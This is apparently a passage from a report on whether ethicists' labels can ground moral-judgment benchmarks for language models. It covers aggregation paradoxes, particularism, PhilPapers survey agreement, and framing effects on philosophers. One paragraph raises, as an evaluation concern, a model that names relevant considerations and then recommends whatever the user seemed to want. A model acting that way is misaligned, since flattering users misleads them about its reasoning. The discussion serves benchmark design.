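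Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has no answer. Reasonable economists disagree about whether a tax cut raised employment, even though it either did or didn't. But a benchmark needs an answer key, and an answer that neither side can prove to the other is no use in one. Economists can hope for better data, but it is hard to say what observation would settle a dispute between a utilitarian and a Kantian. So the argument from disagreement works against giving contested cases a single verdict, even if those cases have right answers.

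The size of the exception for extreme cases depends on where "extreme" begins, which Snoswell and colleagues don't specify. Driving children while drunk probably qualifies, but driving at seven on Monday after drinking until late on Sunday probably doesn't. If most of the cases people bring to a model are like the second, the exception is small. Surveys of how far ethicists agree are only indirect evidence of its size.

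### A vote among three ethicists

Combining experts' judgments causes trouble even when each expert reasons perfectly. Suppose the Sunday drinker made you promise secrecy before he told you the secret. Three ethicists agree that you must keep silent if and only if the promise is binding and no third party is in danger. They vote as follows.

| | The promise binds | No third party is endangered | Silence is required |
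|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second ethicist | Yes | No | No |
| Third ethicist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The second ethicist worries about Monday morning, and the third thinks a promise doesn't bind someone who made it without knowing what it would involve. Each ethicist's row follows the agreed rule, but the majority's row at the bottom breaks it, because most of the ethicists accept each condition for silence, yet most reject silence.

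Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts, where one majority of judges may find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant broke it, yet most judges vote that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that any group that decides linked questions separately by majority may contradict itself, even if each member's answers are consistent.

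This would be a serious defect in a benchmark. If the builders set each layer of the label by majority vote, a model that reasons validly from the first two layers would be marked wrong, while a model that matches all three would get full marks for a position that no ethicist holds and that nobody could derive from the rule.

The builders could count only the votes on the verdict, which gives "you may tell". Or they could count only the votes on the two conditions and derive the verdict, which gives "you must keep silent", although two of the three experts reject it. A dataset built by the second method could even contain verdicts that all of its experts reject. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each condition wins two votes out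 of three, but every employee rejects one of them and so opposes the sacrifice.

A cleverer voting rule won't help unless the builders give something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a theorem that covers linked questions like these. Suppose a rule

- accepts any consistent set of judgments from each person,
- always returns a complete and consistent set for the group,
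- settles each question using only the votes on that question, and
- respects unanimity.

The only rules that meet all four requirements are dictatorships, which copy the same person's judgments every time. Giving up completeness would probably do the least harm. The builders could record that the panel accepts both conditions and leave the verdict blank.

Snoswell and colleagues think there is a "high probability" that a population's combined judgments will be inconsistent or unreasonable. The voting example shows only that inconsistency is possible, but simple assumptions give an estimate of its frequency. If each of three ethicists independently accepts each condition with probability one half, 6 of the 64 equally likely voting patterns produce the contradiction, or about 9 per cent. The figure is 12 per cent if the probability of accepting each condition is 60 per cent, and 4 per cent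 if it is 90 per cent. A larger panel can make the contradiction more likely. At 60 per cent, only about 36 per cent of a very large panel would accept both conditions, so the majority would almost always accept each condition and reject the conclusion. Real ethicists' answers are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Unlike a court, a dataset doesn't have to reach a single decision. Its builders can keep each ethicist's labels in a separate row, and every row will be consistent. The voting problem is therefore a good argument against merging experts' labels but a poor one against collecting them.

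### Features that change their force

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's work raises a doubt about whether anyone can write down the norms, whereas the arguments so far are mostly about verdicts. His *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of general principles. His main reason is that a feature can change its moral force from one case to another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but Dancy thinks you have no reason at all to do so if you find out that he stole it from a library. A feature's force can even reverse. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse.

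If Dancy is right, a finite list of rules for applying norms can never be fully relied on. A rule that fits a hundred cases may fail in the next one, and how much a promise matters in one case is a poor guide to how much it matters in another. The shared list of norms that Kierans and colleagues want would then be a list of rough generalisations.

Dancy, a particularist, still thinks that someone with good judgment can see what matters in a particular case and get it right. A particularist annotator could fill in most of the bus-driver table and leave the "norm engaged" row blank. Dancy's vocabulary would even improve the table, because it distinguishes features that favour an act from features that enable or disable other features. For example, the fact that nobody forced you to promise isn't itself a reason to keep the promise, but it enables the promise to be a reason. An annotator could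 use "disabled" for a promise that had no force from the start, which numerical weights record poorly.

Many philosophers think moral principles could exist even if a feature's moral force changes from case to case. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), argue that a principle can include the conditions under which a feature counts. "Return what you borrow to its rightful owner" covers the case of the stolen book. It is unclear whether the list of such conditions is finite, but a dataset can use incomplete rules, just as doctors use the GMC's. The dataset's builders could test the rules by asking ethicists to judge new cases directly and counting how often the rules give a different answer.

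In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), Henry Richardson argues that neither deduction from fixed rules nor intuitive weighing is enough to extend norms to new cases. He says we often make a norm more specific by adding clauses about who should do what, when, how or to whom. The new version must be a narrower form of the old one, and it is justified by how well it fits with the other norms we accept.

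The norm about keeping confidences can be stated in at least two ways: "keep a friend's confidence unless silence exposes others to grave harm", or "keep a friend's confidence about matters that are only his own business". Both permit you to report the drunk driver, and both require silence about harmless weekend drinking. They differ if the friend confides that he has been padding his timesheets. The first version requires silence because the padding exposes nobody to grave harm, but the second does not because the padding is also his employer's business.

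On Richardson's account, then, annotators can write finite rules, but the rules are provisional. An ethicist would have to record which version of a rule she used, because her labels on the two original bus cases wouldn't show it. If the timesheet case later led her to revise the rule, someone would have to recheck the older labels. Two ethicists could also start from the same norm and specify it differently, each with a coherent set of commitments.

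### Labels relative to a theory

Kierans and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by making every label relative to a theory. An error theorist can accept such a label, and so can people who reasonably disagree, because each of their theories gets its own label. Kierans and colleagues hold that moral theories and their principles are already well documented, and that the main task is to organise them into a form that benchmarks can use.

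Snoswell and colleagues doubt that moral cases have a ground truth, but they still want expert data. They call for examples of good moral reasoning under a range of sensible theories, and count collecting these examples among the field's most urgent tasks. They also want researchers to compare models with human experts at each step of an argument.

Existing datasets often don't define the moral theory they rely on. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 datasets and counted a theory as defined if the dataset's builders gave anything more than its name, even a single sentence about justice. Nine datasets gave only a name, and eight more specified no theoretical basis.

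Naming a moral theory doesn't settle the correct label, because the theory's supporters disagree about what it implies. Kant argued that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, argued in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that Kant's test of universal law permits the lie, but his principle of treating people as ends forbids it. An annotator asked for "the Kantian verdict" on this case must first decide which formula to use and how to interpret it.

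Even the wording of a principle can change the labels. Kierans and colleagues describe the Kantian principle as a prohibition on using people as *mere* means. A footnote in LaCroix and Luccioni's paper omits "mere" and describes it as a prohibition on using a human agent as a means to an end. Read literally, that version would forbid parents to rely on a bus driver to get their children to school. LaCroix and Luccioni make clear in their main text that they don't intend this, but a model or annotator working from a list of principles would have only the words on the list. They also find it less obvious what the Kantian should say about diverting the trolley, one of the most discussed cases in moral philosophy.

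Virtue ethicists have similar disputes. Suppose you report the drunk driver out of spite, because he owes you money. Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an act is right if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances, so reporting him is presumably right. Michael Slote judges acts by the motives they express, so this one looks wrong. Dataset builders who label the act "permissible" under virtue ethics have adopted Hursthouse's view over Slote's, perhaps without noticing.

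Kierans and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they note that a model may do well on one version of consequentialism and badly on another, which makes the scores hard to compare. Using the same version in every benchmark would make the scores comparable, but agreeing to use one reading of Kant, for example, doesn't make it the best reading. "Organising" the theories therefore involves a good deal of philosophical judgment.

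Dataset builders could remove much of the disagreement by naming the version of a theory as well as the theory, but annotators will still differ over whether a particular act uses someone merely as a means. Naming versions also makes labelling a lot more work. Kierans and colleagues list five traditions (consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism). With three versions of each, 1,000 cases would need 15,000 labels, each with its own justification. The more precisely the builders spell out a theory, the more the test checks whether a model can follow written instructions.

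Theory-relative labels are a fair test of whether a model can derive a conclusion from a principle, but they can't show that its answer is good advice for a user who asks what to do.

### Clear cases and ranges of answers

Another reply is to label only the cases on which nearly everyone agrees. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves accept that different theories often recommend the same act, though possibly for different reasons. In those cases, builders can label the verdict without choosing a theory. Because the reasons may differ, builders will find fewer cases with an agreed justification than with an agreed verdict. Labelling only agreed cases would also leave out most of the cases for which people need advice.

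Contested cases could instead have several acceptable answers. Snoswell and colleagues propose judging a model as we judge each other, by whether it is reasonable. A reasonable agent

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range,
- supports them with adequate reasons,
- is consistent across morally similar situations, and
- makes reasonable mistakes.

The idea is that people can predict and cooperate with such an agent even when they disagree with it.

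Accepting a range of verdicts can make a test too easy. In the vote on the Sunday drinker, the three ethicists split between the two possible verdicts, so if both are acceptable, every model passes. The test becomes harder if the builders accept only whole rows, meaning one ethicist's answers in all three columns. There are eight ways to fill in the columns with yes or no, and only three match an ethicist's answers. A model that guessed at random would then pass three times in eight, and one that copied the majority in every column would fail, as it should, because no ethicist gave that combination of answers.

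Somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the builders accept any answer that one expert supports, an eccentric expert can widen the range, but if they require a majority, they may exclude a respectable minority view. Under the lawyers' code that Bok described, the drunk driver's lawyer might have had to keep silent, and it isn't obvious whether a panel should call silence unreasonable or merely mistaken. Snoswell and colleagues credit a few papers with assessing whether verdicts are reasonable, yet they later describe this criterion as "still untouched", so even they seem unsure what would satisfy it.

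Clausen and colleagues prefer to measure how consistent and how certain a model's judgments are. Measuring consistency across different cases still requires labels for which differences are morally relevant, although the approach seems to avoid the need for a moral answer key. Without those labels, a model that kept the friend's secret in both bus cases would look consistent, even though the cases differ in a way that matters.

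### Labelling what matters

Perhaps, then, experts should label the considerations and leave the verdict open. The three ethicists disagree about whether you may tell, but all think that the promise and the danger to children bear on the answer. *MOREBENCH* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach by scoring a model's reasoning as well as the outcome.

The *Nature* paper by Haas, May and colleagues (February 2026) gives a reason for this approach. May's university, UAB, reports that they distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). A model may perform well because it has read the standard test questions and the commentary on them. They therefore want questions that no model has seen, including one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.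 They also want to vary each question's details and format, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions when asked for a brief open-ended response instead of a multiple-choice one.

Some of the changed details should affect the answer and others shouldn't. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week doesn't matter. A test like this only needs correct labels for whether each detail is relevant, and people who disagree about hard verdicts can probably agree on many of those labels.

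However, the labels have to be specific to each case. The day of the week makes no difference to most lies, but in the bus case it determines whether the friend's drinking endangers anyone. Moral theories also differ on relevance. A utilitarian thinks a promise matters only through its effects, such as the friend's distress and the loss of trust, while a Kantian may regard it as binding in itself. Both would label "he told you in confidence" as relevant, but for different reasons.

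Kierans and colleagues warn that a model may also earn credit for mentioning considerations without using them. It could mention the promise, the children and the driver's job, and then recommend whatever the user seemed to want. To catch this, an expert would have to label how the considerations combine, which brings back much of the disagreement about verdicts.

Haas, May and colleagues don't think a better-designed test can remove the problem of pluralism. Because moral norms vary between cultures and domains, they suggest the world may eventually need a global initiative to develop culturally specific tests of moral competence. Test builders could score models against local opinion, but a model could then earn marks for repeating a local prejudice, such as the anti-Roma views that Talat and colleagues describe. The builders could instead ask local experts how local norms apply. Those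 experts would disagree too, so the builders would still have to name a moral theory for each label or accept more than one answer.

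## How often ethicists agree

Snoswell and colleagues believe that most hard moral problems divide reasonable people. If they are right, a panel of ethicists will often fail to agree on a label. How often the panel agrees depends on what it is asked, because two ethicists can reach the same verdict from different theories, or share a theory and disagree about what it implies. Agreement on theories, principles and cases therefore has to be counted separately.

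### What philosophers said in 2020

In October and November 2020, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the second PhilPapers Survey, a multiple-choice questionnaire for professional philosophers. They invited 7,685 people, mostly from English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Respondents could accept or lean towards an answer, endorse several, or reply that the question was unclear or had no answer.

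The shares below come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and count only people who endorsed a single answer. "Other" covers everyone else who responded, including those who combined answers. The last two columns are calculated from the shares. If a fraction *p* of respondents chose an answer, the chance that two people picked at random both chose it is *p*², and adding up the squares gives the chance that they agree. For the trolley switch, this is 0.625² + 0.126² ≈ 0.41. The sum leaves out "Other" because two people in that group may disagree. The final column covers only people who chose one of the listed answers.

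| Question | Answers (per cent) | Two respondents agree | Two who chose an answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative theory | Virtue ethics 25.0, consequentialism 21.4, deontology 19.7, other 33.8 | 15% | 34% |
| Does "ought" imply "can"? | Yes 62.7, no 28.1, other 9.2 | 47% | 57% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible 47.1, only products 23.9, neither 16.5, other 12.5 | 31% | 40% |
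| Human genetic engineering | Permissible 64.2, impermissible 19.5, other 16.3 | 45% | 64% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75.0, permissible 17.7, other 7.2 | 59% | 69% |
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 81.4, impermissible 12.8, other 5.8 | 68% | 76% |
| Footbridge | Don't push 55.8, push 21.6, other 22.6 | 36% | 60% |
| Trolley switch | Switch 62.5, don't switch 12.6, other 24.9 | 41% | 72% |

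Philosophers disagree about normative theory about as much as is possible with three options. Two philosophers picked at random from those who chose one of the three theories would agree 34 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the theories had been equally popular.

Respondents agreed only a little more on principles. More than a quarter rejected "ought implies can", the principle that nobody is obliged to do what they can't do. They also disagreed about whether morality depends on general principles at all. About 53 per cent chose generalism, the view that it does, and 32 per cent chose Dancy's particularism.

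Agreement varies a lot across the applied questions. Two philosophers who gave an answer would probably agree about abortion but not about eating animals. These questions are about kinds of act, and their wording removes most of the difficulty of applying a norm. The abortion question specifies "no special circumstances", and the one about animals specifies "ordinary circumstances". Both phrases exclude circumstances that might change the verdict, so the answers don't show whether philosophers would agree on which ones do.

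### Why divided theorists can agree on a case

Ethicists agree more on cases than on theories partly because a yes-or-no question allows only two answers. Suppose three theories have equal support and everyone follows their theory strictly. At least two of the theories must give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, so two people chosen at random will agree at least five times in nine. In a large group, agreement on a question with two options can't fall below 50 per cent, so the 60 per cent for the footbridge is unimpressive.

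Support for consequentialism can't fully explain the 72 per cent for the switch. About 31 per cent of respondents endorsed consequentialism, alone or with another theory, and 63 per cent thought you should switch. Even if every consequentialist favoured switching, more than half of the people who did must have had other reasons. A deontologist may think that diverting the trolley is allowed because the one person's death is a side effect of saving the five, whereas pushing someone off the footbridge uses his death as the means of saving them.

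Theories also overlap because philosophers test them against cases. If a theory required leaving a drunk man in charge of a school bus, it would lose supporters or they would add an exception. Rival theories that survive this testing will tend to agree on clear cases and differ on cases that nobody used to test them, or where their supporters are willing to accept an unusual conclusion.

The survey didn't collect reasons, so it can't show how much philosophers who gave the same verdict would differ in their justifications.

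### What the survey's format hides

A quarter of respondents to the PhilPapers survey gave no simple answer to the switch case, which philosophers have discussed for half a century. Of all respondents, 7.7 per cent were undecided, 6.2 per cent said there was no fact of the matter and 5.1 per cent found the question too unclear. Some of the rest proposed their own answers, in which "permissible" was among the most common words. The question asks what one *ought* to do, so neither option fits a philosopher who thinks both choices are allowed. An annotation scheme with the same two options would record some of these people as disagreeing with colleagues who hold similar views.

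Only 6.2 per cent of respondents said there was no fact of the matter in the switch case, although about 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral anti-realism. At least three-quarters of the anti-realists must therefore have given another answer, and most of them presumably gave a verdict. Philosophers who doubt that there are moral facts still seem willing to judge cases.

Most respondents weren't ethicists. The survey gives separate figures for specialists where their answers differed significantly from non-specialists', and these figures exclude "other" responses. Among specialists in normative ethics, 88 per cent would switch in the switch case, compared with 82 per cent of non-specialists, and 24 per cent would push in the footbridge case, compared with 29 per cent. Two randomly chosen specialists would agree about 79 per cent of the time on the switch case and 63 per cent on the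 footbridge case, compared with 71 and 58 per cent for two non-specialists. Specialists were also more likely to be moral generalists (76 per cent, compared with 59).

So ethicists agree with each other slightly more than other philosophers do, at least on these questions. That could be because they have learned something, or because people with certain views are more likely to go into ethics, and we can't tell which from the survey. Specialists don't always hold the majority view more often than others do. Only 41 per cent of applied ethicists thought it permissible to eat both animals and animal products, against 55 per cent of everyone else.

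Individual philosophers also change their minds. Among people who answered both this survey and the first one in 2009, the share choosing to switch the trolley fell from 75 to 67 per cent. Experiments have also found that answers to the two trolley questions depend on which comes first. An ethicist may therefore label the same case differently ten years later, or soon after reading a different case.

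The sample is also skewed. Four in five respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more willing to respond than specialists in ethics. Correcting for specialism and gender lowers the share who favour switching by about three percentage points, so these biases are probably small. The choice of questions is a bigger problem. The organisers wanted questions that philosophers would recognise and that suited multiple choice, which favours famous disputes such as the trolley cases. The survey did not ask the 1,785 philosophers about uncontroversial cases, such as whether a drunk man may drive a school bus, on which agreement would surely be far above 72 per cent.

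### Clinical ethicists and real patients

Many hospitals have ethics consultants, who advise staff and families on hard decisions such as whether to withdraw treatment. Their job is to apply norms to particular patients, so how often they agree is closer to what a benchmark builder needs to know.

The obvious way to measure agreement is to give many consultants the same patient and compare their recommendations. Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking wrote about patients in a persistent vegetative state in *JAMA* in 1993, and again with Daskal in *Ethics consultants' recommendations for life-prolonging treatment of patients in persistent vegetative state* (2007). Both papers concern whether to prolong the life of someone who is awake but shows no awareness. This is among the hardest questions in medicine, so even perfect data on it would be a poor guide to how consultants handle a routine breach of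 confidence.

Records of actual consultations cover a wider range of decisions, but the participants don't judge independently. *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* describes 27 consultation cases, of which 21 (78 per cent) ended in a recommendation that all parties accepted. In 13 of those 21, the group advised starting or continuing treatment, and in seven it advised limiting it. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the consensus rate is about 59 to 89 per cent.

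People agree more easily after a meeting than when they have never spoken. A junior doctor may defer to a senior one, and a group that can't agree on whether to continue treatment may settle on continuing it for a limited time. Some of the 13 recommendations to treat came with a time limit or a plan to reassess, which people with different views of the case could accept. But discussion can also remove disagreements that were only about the facts, and a family may know things about the patient's wishes that nobody wrote down. The 78 per cent is probably higher than the rate at which the consultants would agree independently, but these records can't show by how much.

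Consultants don't seem to work from a common set of texts. Kusterbeck, writing for Relias Media, reports that Kelly Turner and colleagues surveyed 95 ethics consultants and educators, who between them named 451 different references. That count may overstate the differences, because two textbooks can teach the same principles and some of the references were for teaching. The survey still fits the finding by Kierans and colleagues that benchmarks have no shared list of norms. If consultants cite different sources for the same advice, someone would have to work out when two citations represent the same norm.

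### Panels that rate models

Recent studies have asked ethicists to judge language models, but the results do not show how often ethicists agree on cases. In the best-known study, *Exploring the potential utility of AI large language models for medical ethics*, Balas, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4. Six ethicists assessed its responses to eight complex vignettes for relevance, reasoning, depth, clarity and acceptability, according to *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno (2024), in *Large language models in medical ethics*, write that the study found GPT-4 could identify and articulate complex issues but was less good at capturing their depth. They conclude that such models are "useful but not expert".

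The ethicists rated somebody else's answers rather than labelling the cases themselves. Two of them might both call a response clear and well reasoned even if one would have advised the opposite. The "acceptability" rating is the closest to a verdict on the case, but an ethicist can find an answer acceptable without thinking it is the best one. High agreement on these ratings therefore wouldn't show that the panel agreed about the patients' cases, and low agreement might only mean that some members rate more harshly than others.

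*From bytes to bedside* (BMJ, 2023) acknowledges that it used a limited number of dilemmas and a select group of ethicists. Its eight cases would be too few to measure agreement well even if the ethicists had given their own verdicts. If two of them agreed on six of the eight, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their underlying rate of agreement would run from 35 to 97 per cent.

Other panels are even smaller. In *Exploring the medical ethical limitations of GPT-4 in clinical decision-making scenarios*, one clinician and one ethicist scored the model's advice from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two scores. They reviewed a case in detail only if the scores differed by more than two points, so a 2 from the clinician and a 4 from the ethicist became a 3 without detailed review.

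One study used more ordinary dilemmas, comparing GPT-4's answers to readers' questions from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* advice column, with those of its columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Marginal Revolution's *GPT as ethical advisor* (2024) reproduces the abstract. Online participants, business students and a panel of academics and clergy rated how useful the advice was, and their ratings showed no significant difference between Appiah and the model. Such questions are good material for studying how norms apply in everyday life. But usefulness ratings again don't measure agreement, because two pieces of advice can be equally useful to think about and recommend different things.

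*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations* avoids the need for expert agreement. It measures how much recommendations from five families of models vary when the models receive the same cases repeatedly. The cases deliberately have no reference answers because, the paper argues, medical ethics often requires weighing competing principles. This is a reasonable way to study stability, but as the paper says, it can't determine whether any recommendation is right.

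### Do doctors agree more?

Disagreement among ethicists would be a special obstacle only if they disagreed much more than other experts whose labels researchers rely on. Physicians, for example, labelled data for HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. They read a conversation, a model's response and a criterion, and marked whether the response met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Physicians who graded the same case disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

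Agreement of 77.5 per cent looks respectable, but the physicians marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, so by chance alone two of them would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65 per cent of cases. Treating every case as having two graders, which is true of 94 per cent of them, gives a kappa of about

(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36.

The same calculation works for the three PhilPapers questions that offered "permissible" and "impermissible" as answers, on abortion, capital punishment and genetic engineering. Two philosophers who gave an answer would agree on 70 per cent of these on average. Pooling the three questions, chance agreement is 52 per cent, which gives

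(0.700 − 0.523) / (1 − 0.523) ≈ 0.37.

By this measure, philosophers agree about three public controversies roughly as well as doctors agree about whether a chatbot's answer meets a written criterion. The match is partly luck, since a different three questions would give a different kappa. The calculation also leaves out the 6 to 16 per cent of philosophers who chose neither answer, which makes agreement look higher than it was. But the moral questions were famous disputes, while many of the health questions put to the chatbot were routine. Philosophers would probably agree at least as well on ordinary cases as they do on capital punishment.

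Other medical tasks produce similar disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference standard 75 per cent of the time overall, but 48 per cent for atypia, a borderline kind of abnormal cell growth. When pathologists saw the same atypia slide twice, their second reading matched their first in 53 per cent of cases. In field trials of the American psychiatric manual, clinicians' agreement on major depression had a kappa of 0.28. Researchers still build medical datasets, and hardly anyone concludes from these figures that biopsies have no correct reading.

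Doctors and ethicists may differ more in why they disagree than in how much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4 per cent of the variance in grades, so HealthBench doesn't contain large camps of strict and lenient doctors. Philosophers seem to form something like camps. Nearly everyone in the PhilPapers Survey who would push the man off the footbridge would also divert the trolley, whereas people who wouldn't push were divided about diverting it. Adding more doctors to each case will steadily improve the average if their disagreements are mostly unsystematic, but adding more ethicists will mainly give a more precise count of each camp if their disagreements follow their theories.

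HealthBench also offers some evidence about which disagreements can be reduced. Other physicians had tagged some of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases where information was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, compared with 13.2 per cent of cases with no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on only 13.4 per cent, which suggests that doctors can agree on how to grade an answer even when medicine hasn't settled the question.

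The same might be true of moral cases. Two ethicists who disagree about the friend who drinks on Sunday night may be imagining different amounts of alcohol, and might agree if the case stated the amount. But even in medicine the tags explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and more detail about the footbridge will not reconcile a Kantian with a utilitarian who would push.

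### Everyday norms

None of these studies measures how much ethicists working independently agree on how norms apply to everyday cases. MoReBench reports a kappa of 0.75, but this measures agreement on its scoring criteria, which is a different task.

The closest evidence on how often ethicists agree is a survey about ordinary duties. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and staying in touch with one's mother. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some of these. Their answers are about general norms, much like a crowd worker's rule of thumb. Two professors might agree that you should ring your mother regularly, yet disagree about whether you should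 if she is cruel to your children, has asked you to stop, or always rings you first.

Disagreement among ethicists is therefore a weaker explanation for the missing dataset than it first appears. Ethicists are deeply divided over theory, so they would probably justify their verdicts differently, but the surveys provide little evidence of how they would label a broken promise or an awkward secret. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by sending the same hundred everyday cases to a few dozen ethicists and asking for a verdict on each, the norm behind it and any fact that would change the verdict.

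## Are ethicists better judges? Experiments on moral expertise

Agreement among a few dozen ethicists on a hundred everyday cases would not by itself show that their labels should count for more than crowd workers' labels. Ethicists are expensive and hard to recruit, so a dataset builder needs a reason to think they do some part of the job better.

Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that someone who knows the moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather the facts and think them over, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who doesn't. The philosopher Sarah McGrath raised the problem of how anyone could check this. *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (Schmittat and Burgmer, 2020) contrasts morality with chess, where a player wins or loses, and chemistry, where an experiment works or fails. It cites McGrath for the view that moral expertise can't exist because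 moral issues have no such definitive answers. Even if moral experts exist, dataset builders can't identify them by their track record, because they would need the right answers to score it.

Experimenters can partly test moral judgment without knowing the right answers. If someone's judgment of a case depends on something morally irrelevant, such as which case they read before it, that judgment is unreliable. Passing such a test is little evidence of expertise, since a person who called every act permissible would also pass. But if ethicists fail as often as everyone else, that counts against giving their verdicts extra weight.

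### Which case comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, academics from other fields and people outside universities. In one pair, the first case involved diverting a trolley with a switch and the other involved pushing someone into its path. Of the philosophers who read the switch case first, 54 per cent rated the two acts equally good or bad, compared with 73 per cent of those who read the push case first. People's opinions about pushing are fairly stable, but they tend to rate the switch more like pushing if they have just rated pushing.

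Academics from other fields shifted about as much, from 55 to 71 per cent. The 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a specialism or competence in ethics did too, from 50 to 75 per cent.

The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted. After the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Sixty-two per cent of philosophers who had read the switch case first endorsed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read the push case first. Some philosophers apparently chose a principle to fit verdicts that the order had produced. An annotator who did this would fill in the "norm engaged" row of a label to match her verdict, and the norm would look like independent support for that verdict.

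For the follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This group took about twice as long as the other half and were less likely to rate the two acts the same (39 per cent, against 54), but the order of the cases influenced them just as much.

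On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral, participants rated the switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. This shift of 0.62 standard deviations moved the average from mildly good to just on the bad side. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two acts the same rose from 26 to 56 per cent when the switch came second. This comparison includes only 99 of them, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 30-point difference is wide, from roughly 12 to 48 points.

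Two results were more favourable to philosophers. Philosophers showed slightly smaller order effects on the trolley cases than other academics did, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). An earlier finding that the order of cases affected their endorsement of the doctrine of double effect also failed to replicate, with 59 per cent of philosophers endorsing it in one order and 62 per cent in the other.

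Philosophers' answers about a different principle did shift with the case they had read. Some participants had read a case about dropping a man through a trapdoor by pulling a lever, and others had read the push case. When asked whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them less personally, 32 per cent of philosophers in the trapdoor group said "better", compared with 22 per cent in the push group. There is therefore good evidence that irrelevant details sway philosophers' verdicts on cases like these, but only mixed evidence that such details sway their principles.

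### Saved or killed

The 2015 experiment also used a problem devised by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless you act. You can save 200 for certain, or gamble on a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Another version describes the same options by how many people will die. Among philosophers, 79 per cent chose the gamble when the wording mentioned deaths, and 32 per cent when it mentioned lives saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. The wording made a difference of 47 points for the philosophers and 40 for the others, and these two effects weren't significantly different.

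An effect this large would distort a dataset's agreement figures. On these numbers, two philosophers would agree about 62 per cent of the time if they read the same wording, averaged over the two wordings, and about 40 per cent of the time if they read different ones. A dataset builder who shows everyone the same wording will get more agreement, but part of the increase will come from a bias the annotators share.

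Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on lay people and on ethicists, meaning people with a graduate degree in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that diverts a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants rated how far they agreed that he should make the noise. The statement they rated described the result either as the five being saved or as the fisherman being killed.

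Across all five scenarios, framing affected both groups' judgments, and the effect was smaller for ethicists, though not significantly so. Ethicists showed a clear effect only on the problem based on Tversky and Kahneman's, while lay people also responded to the wording of the shark case. Ethicists were less biased than lay people on both. When Schwitzgebel asked whether these differences would survive a correction for testing several scenarios, Wiegmann replied that only the difference on the Tversky and Kahneman problem would.

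The two teams disagree about whether philosophers have an advantage on the best-known framing problem. Schwitzgebel wondered whether sampling error or some difference in the materials or participants explained the disagreement. It doesn't seem to be because Horvath and Wiegmann tested only people trained in ethics, since philosophers with more expertise showed no smaller effects in the 2015 experiment.

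Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) reported that philosophers judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no significant effect of this kind in ethicists or lay people, and think it probably doesn't exist. They conclude that nobody can predict by reflection alone which biases ethicists will avoid. An evaluation builder would therefore have to test the annotators to find out which biases they have.

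### Is a quick verdict the right test?

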